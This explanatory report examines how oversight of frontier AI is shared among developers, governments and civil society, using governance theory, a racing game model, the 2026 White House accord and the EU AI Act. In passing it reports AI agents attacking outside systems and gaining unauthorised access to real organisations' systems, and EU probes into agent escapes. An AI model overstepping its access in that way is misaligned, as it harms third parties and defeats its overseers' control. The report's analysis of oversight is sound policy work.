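# How oversight of frontier AI is shared among developers, states and civil society

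## Frontier AI, the tasks of oversight and three modes of governance

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems built on them, such as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies, called developers, train these models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those in China include Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Developers share oversight of their work with governments, outside evaluators and civil society, meaning the charities, research groups and campaigns that belong to neither business nor the state. These parties disagree about who should have final authority.

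Overseers also have to keep track of which models count as frontier AI, because this changes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international body based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The boundary shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the frontier, or become a new concern because somebody connected it to a payment system. This definition suits analysis better than law, because an official who has to say which companies a rule covers needs a number or a test that capability alone doesn't provide.

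The dispute over oversight starts with unequal knowledge. Developers often know more than anyone downstream about how they trained and tested a model and which capabilities they regard as dangerous. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) treats this as a serious reason for placing controls close to developers. Its clearest example of this view is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who argued in a June 2026 essay for technical testing and auditing of frontier models, and for blocking or reversing the release of any that fall short of safety standards. The paper contrasts this with a rival view that focuses on the organisations that use models and the actions the models take there.

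Who should make decisions about a system is a separate question from who knows most about it. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, acknowledges that companies can often move faster than governments, but argues that they may lack incentives to consider the wider effects on society, may compromise on safety under competitive pressure, and may lack the legitimacy to decide for whole populations.

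Governments have a better claim to legitimacy but often lack the means to oversee frontier AI. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Public documents can miss what an agency does in private, so the real gap may be narrower. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that top-down regulation may itself be a poor fit for AI. A government would also struggle to control everything alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the chain from model to computing power, application and deployment crosses borders, and that no organisation holds all of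 it.

### Five tasks, and who holds them in a restaurant kitchen

Oversight is easier to argue about as five separate tasks: setting standards, getting information about what the overseen party is doing, judging that information against the standards, deciding whether the activity may go ahead or must stop, and imposing consequences on a party that falls short or rewarding one that does well. One body can hold all five tasks, or each can belong to a different body.

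The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), divides any regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. He notes that the same body usually makes and enforces a rule, but that these can be separate bodies. The five tasks divide the regulator's role a little further. This is useful for AI because the weaknesses that the 24-country assessment found in governments roughly correspond to getting information and judging it.

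Restaurant hygiene in England shows how widely the tasks of oversight can be shared. Food hygiene law sets the standard. According to the Food Standards Agency's *How food hygiene ratings work*, the agency, a government body, runs a rating scheme with local councils. A council officer visits each business, checks how it handles food, the condition of the premises and how it manages safety, then gives it a rating from 0 to 5. The same officer therefore gathers the information and judges it. According to the British government's guidance *Food safety*, it is usually up to the business to confirm that it has made the improvements the officer wanted.

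*The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013* let an officer act quickly against a business but require a court to approve a longer ban. An officer who finds an imminent risk of injury to health can serve a notice that imposes a ban. The notice lapses unless the officer applies to a magistrates' court within three days, and the court can order a longer ban only if it is also satisfied that the risk exists. The authority must compensate the business for its losses if the officer misses the deadline or the court is not satisfied that there was such a risk when the officer served the notice.

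Courts and customers both impose consequences on food businesses, although customers have no authority to give orders. Anyone who knowingly defies a notice commits an offence. A bad rating should also drive customers away. Business News Wales' *Every Food Business Can Achieve a Food Hygiene Rating of 5* reports research by the agency in which 82% of customers said they would avoid a venue rated 2 or below. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than where they eat, and customers can only act on a rating they see. Wales has required businesses to display their ratings since 2013. The Food Standards Agency describes the scheme in England as voluntary, and in March 2026 it was still working on proposals for compulsory display.

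### Kooiman's three modes

Jan Kooiman, a Dutch scholar of public administration, developed a vocabulary for describing how the actors who share the tasks of governing deal with one another. He had spent four years as assistant to the leader of the Labour Party in the Dutch parliament, starting in the late 1960s, and he wanted ideas about governing that would work in practice. In *Governing as Governance* (2003), he argued that no single agency can govern a diverse, complex and fast-changing society legitimately and effectively by itself, because knowledge is spread across many actors and problems rarely have one cause.

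The 2003 book defines governing as all the interactions in which public and private actors try to solve societal problems or create societal opportunities, along with care for the institutions around those interactions and for their normative foundation. It uses "governance" to mean the theory of governing. Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive Governance and Governability*, gave nearly the same definition to governance itself: "the whole of interactions taken to solve societal problems and to create societal opportunities", including the principles that guide those interactions and the care of the institutions that enable and control them. Kooiman (2016), in *Interactive governance and governability*, kept that version almost unchanged. It covers everything from a statute to a company's decision to hold back a model. Because it excludes very little, the modes are needed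 to distinguish one kind of governance from another.

The three modes of governance are self-governance, hierarchical governance and co-governance. In the opening chapter of *Fish for Life* (2005), Kooiman and Bavinck call them ideal types, which real arrangements will seldom match exactly.

In self-governance, actors manage their own affairs outside the scope of government. Kooiman and colleagues argue that this capacity arises without governments creating it, and that governing a society would be impossible without it. Their examples come mainly from fishing. Local communities have long made rules for the waters they share, for technical reasons or to avoid conflict. Industries also govern themselves. The Fish Site, an aquaculture news outlet, describes cases in which the fishing industry decides the seasons, manages closed areas and runs catch monitoring.

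Hierarchical governance works from the top down, through law and policy, with formal penalties. It is the usual mode between a state and its citizens, and it prevails in the fisheries of richer countries. Its record there is mixed. In a later chapter of *Fish for Life*, Kooiman and Ratana Chuenpagdee report complaints that state management has eroded older self-governing arrangements and replaced them with unworkable ones, and that state subsidies have added to overfishing. They also observe that hierarchy is common in markets, where a multinational company may take command if the state retreats. In debates about AI, hierarchical governance normally means a public authority that sets and enforces binding rules, but hierarchy also exists inside a developer, where managers command staff.

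In co-governance, parties work together for a common purpose, and each puts some of its identity and autonomy at stake. No single actor is in control. The parties give up only part of their autonomy, by mutual agreement, and deal with one another horizontally rather than through a hierarchy. A company that only takes orders from a regulator is not co-governing with it, even if their relations are friendly.

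The best-known form of collaboration in fisheries is co-management, in which fishers and the state run a fishery together. The Marine Stewardship Council is an example of collaboration without the state. The World Wildlife Fund, a conservation charity, and Unilever, a consumer goods company, created the council in 1996 as an independent body to oversee the certification and labelling of fish products. Products from responsibly managed fisheries may carry its logo, and by 2002 more than 105 product lines in ten countries did. That figure measures uptake by business, not the number of fish in the sea. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline (2019) trace how parties with divergent interests fought over the design of the council's standard, then over whether it worked, while competing standards multiplied. They nonetheless judge that such controversy has a mostly positive effect on the shift to sustainability.

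Kooiman and colleagues write that all societies "demonstrate, and require, mixes" of the three modes. It is easy to accept that societies show mixes, since the hygiene scheme alone contains law, partnership and self-checking. The claim that they require mixes is much harder to test, and the fisheries cases illustrate it more than they test it. Kooiman and Chuenpagdee concede that little is known about the quality of such mixes, in fisheries practice or conceptually. For his 2003 book, Kooiman preferred the term "conceptual perspective" to "theory". The framework also reflects a preference, since he and his colleagues recommend broad participation on democratic grounds and expect co-governance to cope best with complexity. The modes are useful for describing who deals with whom, but they are a poor basis for predicting that a particular mix will make AI safer.

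### Daily problems, institutions and principles

Kooiman's scheme also has three orders of governance, which apply to every mode. First-order governance deals with day-to-day problems, which in fisheries include supply, prices and jobs. Second-order governance deals with the institutions within which people solve those problems, for example by setting new quality standards or limits on bycatch, the unwanted animals caught in nets. Third-order governance, or meta-governance, sets the principles and ground rules people use to judge the other two. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations wrote such principles into its 1995 Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries.

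Amodei's proposal can be divided in the same way. Whether a particular model passes its safety test is a daily problem. Who runs the test and who can block a release are institutional questions. The idea that safety should ever override a developer's freedom to release a model is a principle. Two people can share the principle and still disagree completely about the institution, so an apparent clash of values may only be a disagreement about who employs the testers.

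### Who takes part, how they relate, where authority sits

Three questions about any arrangement are easy to run together, partly because the fashionable words for them all sound inclusive.

A process is multi-stakeholder when companies, governments and civil society all take part in it. The term doesn't specify who makes the decisions. A process still counts as multi-stakeholder if a ministry consults developers and charities for a year and then writes the rule alone.

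A mode of governance describes how the parties relate, which is a separate matter from who takes part. In a non-hierarchical mode, no party can command the others; self-governance and co-governance are the standard examples. An arrangement can be non-hierarchical without being multi-stakeholder. The Marine Stewardship Council, for example, began as an agreement between a charity and a company, with no government as a founder. A ministry that consults a range of stakeholders but can still command them is multi-stakeholder and hierarchical.

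Governance also differs in where authority sits. It is distributed when several bodies share the tasks of oversight and none commands all the others, and concentrated when one body holds the tasks or commands whoever does. As Black (2001) explains in *Decentring Regulation*, governments have no monopoly on regulation, which also goes on within and between large organisations, associations and professions, sometimes without official approval. The best-studied form of distributed governance is polycentric governance, in which several partly independent centres of decision have overlapping remits. Distributed authority can coexist with hierarchy. Several bodies share authority over English kitchens, since no council can order magistrates to confirm a closure, but a closure notice is still an order that the owner must obey.

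Self-governance can mean a single firm checking itself or an industry checking its members. Coglianese counts both a business that imposes rules on its employees and a trade association, such as the American Chemistry Council, as possible regulators. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to the capabilities of its models, is an example of single-firm self-governance. Managers can enforce such rules on their staff, but without a law or a contract, nobody outside the firm can hold the managers to them.

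An association has the opposite difficulty. It can write a code for all its members and make it a condition of membership, but it does not run the members. The chemical industry adopted such a code through its Responsible Care programme after the deadly accident at Bhopal, India, in 1984. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* recounts that the programme had neither effective outside inspection nor a means of punishing firms that failed to follow the code. The industry set standards but did little to gather information or impose consequences. *Who Can Say No?* describes a similar weakness in AI, where an agreement among the frontier laboratories does not bind them.

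### A grid for the five tasks

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes that developers be responsible for training procedures, safety testing and documentation, and that the organisations that deploy AI be responsible for local monitoring and human oversight. Regulators and legal institutions would handle standards, liability and enforcement, while civil society and the public would contribute criticism, feedback and democratic pressure. The proposal does not list the decision to allow or stop a release, the most contested task, as a separate responsibility.

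The grid below has a separate row for that decision and a question in every cell. An outside evaluator goes under states if it is a government institute and under civil society if it is an independent non-profit. A commercial auditor doesn't fit neatly in any column. The answers across a row show who shares a task. Identifying the mode of governance requires asking separately, for each pair of parties, whether either can command the other.

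| Task | Developers | States | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Do they write their own limits, alone or together? | Do they write binding rules? | Does it help to draft standards, or publish its own? |
| Getting information | What do they test and record? | What can they demand to see? | What access does it have, and on whose terms? |
| Judging it | Do they grade their own results? | Do they employ people who can assess a model? | Can it publish a verdict that a developer dislikes? |
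| Deciding to allow or stop | Who inside the company can halt a release? | Can they block or reverse a release? | Does it have a veto, a vote or only a voice? |
| Imposing consequences | What happens to staff or members who break the rules? | Which penalties can they apply? | Can it cost a developer customers, staff or reputation? |

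## Self-governance: developers checking themselves and one another

Developers do most of the oversight of frontier AI themselves. They set the limits for their own models, run most of the tests and decide what to release. Their rules for doing so are in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

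### How a safety framework works

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve developers in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ in detail, but the developers all promise that if a model becomes capable of helping to cause a particular kind of serious harm, they will put particular protections in place before going further.

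The condition is a capability threshold. Frameworks typically have one for help with biological or chemical weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for automating AI research. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons was the ability to give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in making and using such a weapon. The developer has considerable discretion in deciding what counts as "significant".

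Staff then test the model by asking it questions, setting it tasks and sometimes comparing how far novices get with and without its help. A fair test has to draw out everything the model can do, so testers may use a version without its usual refusals and give it the tools a determined criminal would have. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

A model that crosses a threshold needs two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft, because anyone who has them can run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limit what ordinary users can get from the model.

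Someone must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided. *Who Can Say No?* proposes testing such arrangements by whether the company can give a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. The paper argues that without such use or testing, the power to stop is only a claim.

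Finally, the company can amend the framework. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.

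Anthropic used its framework in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its staff could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, so the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The framework led the company to accept some burden that no government had ordered. But Anthropic had itself written the threshold, run the tests, judged the results and chosen the safeguards.

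### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to stop training or deploying a model that reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026, in the third version of the policy. The new version instead promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

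Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Tests had also been less conclusive than the company had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had not turned the thresholds into rules for everyone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change in similar terms to Time magazine. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to consider delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

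Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told the magazine he was worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment that raises alarm. A more basic objection is that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models were getting close to the levels the promise was meant for. The company's reasoning about competitors may still be right, but if it is, no developer's framework can be relied on to stop a model when stopping would make that developer lose its position.

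### Pacing as a game

Anthropic's argument can be expressed with simple math. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows, developer A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two chief executives who agree that the pace is too fast will still race if these are their payoffs, and promising each other to slow down doesn't help, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

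If each developer can quickly catch the other cheating and respond, for instance by speeding up again at once, racing alone brings less, say 2 instead of 4. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, slowing if the rival slows (3 instead of 2) and racing if the rival races (1 instead of 0). Mutual restraint is now stable, meaning that neither developer gains by abandoning it alone, but mutual racing remains stable too.

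Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is better for A only if *p* is above one half. In the original game, racing was worth 3*p* + 1, always one point more than slowing, so A's estimate of *p* did not affect its choice.

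Having more developers makes restraint harder. Suppose there are six with the same payoffs, and the others gain nothing from slowing down if even one keeps racing. Each developer then has reason to slow only if it thinks it more likely than not that all five rivals will slow too. If the rivals decide independently, it needs to be about 87% sure that each one will slow.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

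On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that summer. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

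Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei described this step as the key to verifying any promise about pace, so it corresponds to the checking that reduces the gain from cheating.

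Rivals quickly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promising the same access for evaluators, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, writing "Dario is right". More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models before release, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-wide standards body to test them. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults in one another's models, though the same motive could lead them to exaggerate.

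People who spoke of slowing down did not all mean the same thing by it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. A developer that did this would look restrained to anyone counting releases, while using its unreleased models to speed up its own research. Detecting this requires checks on what the company does internally.

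Antitrust law, which exists to stop cartels, is a further difficulty because competitors can violate it by agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. By late October, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs had filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace development. Retaliating against a company that cheats is also harder in practice than in theory when the companies may not be allowed to make the agreement at all.

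The payoffs may be worse than the table suggests. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. A company with commitments this large loses more by slowing. The players are also unequal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown that keeps everyone in place, so rivals have reason to suspect its motives even if they are sincere.

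Amodei thinks that competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which one developer adopts a good practice and others feel pressure to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In game-theory terms, this would raise the payoff for slowing down. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the recruiting effect "a cool dynamic" but warns that candidates may name whatever practice they expect Anthropic to like. He also considers the "top" that Anthropic is racing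 towards woefully inadequate.

A developer sometimes slows down on its own. AP reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and that Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". This fits the game if a faulty release would have hurt OpenAI more than the delay did. It is weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model that worked well when its rivals were about to match it.

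### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Nvidia makes most of the chips for frontier AI, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, did not sign either.

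The accord's text takes up one page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
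2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might "over time" make sense to turn the four steps into law.

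Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text of the accord provides for very little of that. Each company takes responsibility for its own technology, and only the regular meetings bring the companies together. Of the five tasks, a signatory sets its own standards, gathers its own information and shares the judging with an external auditor it hires. Its board can insist on repairs, but the auditor cannot halt a release.

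The audit also checks only whether controls operate as the company intended, so a weak control can pass if it works as designed. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord doesn't name the auditors or give them detailed technical standards to test against. The accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. It doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings, which go to the board. The September text also contained no deadlines.

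On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the government AI task force that Trump had announced in October, and agreed to several deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance, according to White House wording reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitments remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

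AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps in one form or another, or had promised them before. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside staff who assess a developer from within. The December deadline for forming an internal safety team changes little for a developer that had one before September. The January deadline for minimum standards could matter more, particularly if outsiders can read them.

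Enforcement might still come indirectly. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, could punish companies that break them. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. But such a case needs a definite promise, and a court would find it hard to tell whether a company had broken a promise of "robust internal controls".

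### Speed and expertise

Supporters of self-governance argue that politics moves too slowly for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By contrast, a developer can change a filter in an afternoon. Developers also know their own models best, and Mondaq warns that a rule prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete. The libertarian Cato Institute adds that labs can choose specialist auditors without waiting for a government to license them, and that an audit trail could help a court tell recklessness from an accident.

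Anthropic's response to the OpenAI incident shows what inside access makes possible. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. No outside body had those records. However, Anthropic ran the scan only after OpenAI, a competitor, had disclosed a similar problem.

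Expertise helps only if the people who have it can affect the decision. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On that account, the company had the knowledge it needed and staff raised it in time, but executives had the authority to carry on anyway.

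### What companies did with earlier promises

The accord is the third large set of voluntary promises by AI companies in about three years, and researchers have scored the first two. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from leading companies, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

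Those scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but does not disclose how gets no credit, and the low security score probably overstates the problem. Still, if outsiders cannot see whether companies are keeping a commitment, it reassures rivals no more than it reassures the public, and the pacing game required rivals to have that reassurance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that would state when risks become intolerable. More companies joined later, and twelve developers had published a framework by the end of 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have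 reached only 52%. The benchmark is demanding, and a high score would show only that a framework is well written. But the gaps are in the parts that would force a company to stop, since hardly any framework set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capability at which the company would pause development.

The industry also has a standing association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical guidance, funds safety research and runs an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It helps spread knowledge, but it doesn't inspect or punish its members.

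### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two older American industries tried to govern themselves after a disaster, with different results. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme by comparing the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved no faster than other firms, with some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, such a programme attracts firms that want the reputation without doing the work.

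*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that plants owned by firms in a self-regulation program raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. Yet *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, by the same economists, found that participation cut accidents by more than two thirds. One explanation is that an explosion hurts the firm that causes it, while pollution mostly hurts other people. If the same holds for AI, developers will be better at preventing failures that embarrass or damage them than at reducing risks that fall on everyone else.

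The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains how it worked. Every utility with a nuclear plant belonged to it. Teams that included experienced staff from other utilities regularly inspected and graded each plant. INPO's president presented the grades to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's insurer also took the grades into account. By the industry's own figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The government was also tightening its regulation in those years, so the improvement cannot be credited to INPO alone.

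Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it. This is an example of the "shadow of hierarchy", the effect that a credible threat of state action has on voluntary arrangements.

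INPO had inspectors, grades that members cared about and a regulator that could close a plant, none of which Responsible Care had in its early years. INPO kept its grades from the public, so publication does not explain the difference. The utilities also believed that they depended on one another, since another serious accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power throughout the country.

AI developers may come to feel the same way, and Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, whereas most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies. A utility could teach another to run a reactor more safely without losing customers, so it had little to gain from acting alone.

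## Hierarchical governance: what states can require and enforce

Federal law gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the power to shut down the Peach Bottom plant. The European Union's AI Act, three American state laws and China's regulations on AI services give public authorities some comparable powers over frontier AI. All of these laws require developers to disclose information they might prefer to keep private, but only the EU and China have expressly empowered officials to withdraw a model from use. The American states can sue for penalties, but these would be too small to matter much to a large developer.

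### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The rules apply to the "provider" of a model, which for frontier AI is normally the developer. A Californian company has to comply if it offers its model in the EU.

Whether the law covers a model depends first on how much computation went into training it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm in the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks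 of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, so a developer can't avoid the category simply by training more efficiently.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice or by other adequate means.

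The reach of these duties inside a company is unsettled. The wording of *Article 55* covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, but the Act also exempts some research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether *Article 55* or the exemption applies when a model does damage during internal testing.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, reads what developers submit. It can ask for more documents and, if those are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, evaluate the model. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, the servers it runs on, and everything the developer's own employees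 can reach. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

*Article 93* allows the European Commission, after an evaluation, to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses may be fined. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding. In urgent cases, it can order a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings for a fine.

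The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* limits fines to breaches that are intentional or negligent. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the breach to impose one. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court proceedings.

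These procedures protect companies from arbitrary punishment, but they take time. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (early December 2026), a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information and was assessing their replies. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

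### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "much narrower" and "very light-touch" bill that relies on transparency to ensure safety. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern with some additions.

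The three laws share most of their definitions. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest rules and fall outside all three state laws, however dangerous it was. None of the states lets an official designate such a model as covered. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

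The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty. But the developer still chooses the capability thresholds and the safeguards, and it can weaken them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It may also discourage precise promises, because a vague framework is harder to break.

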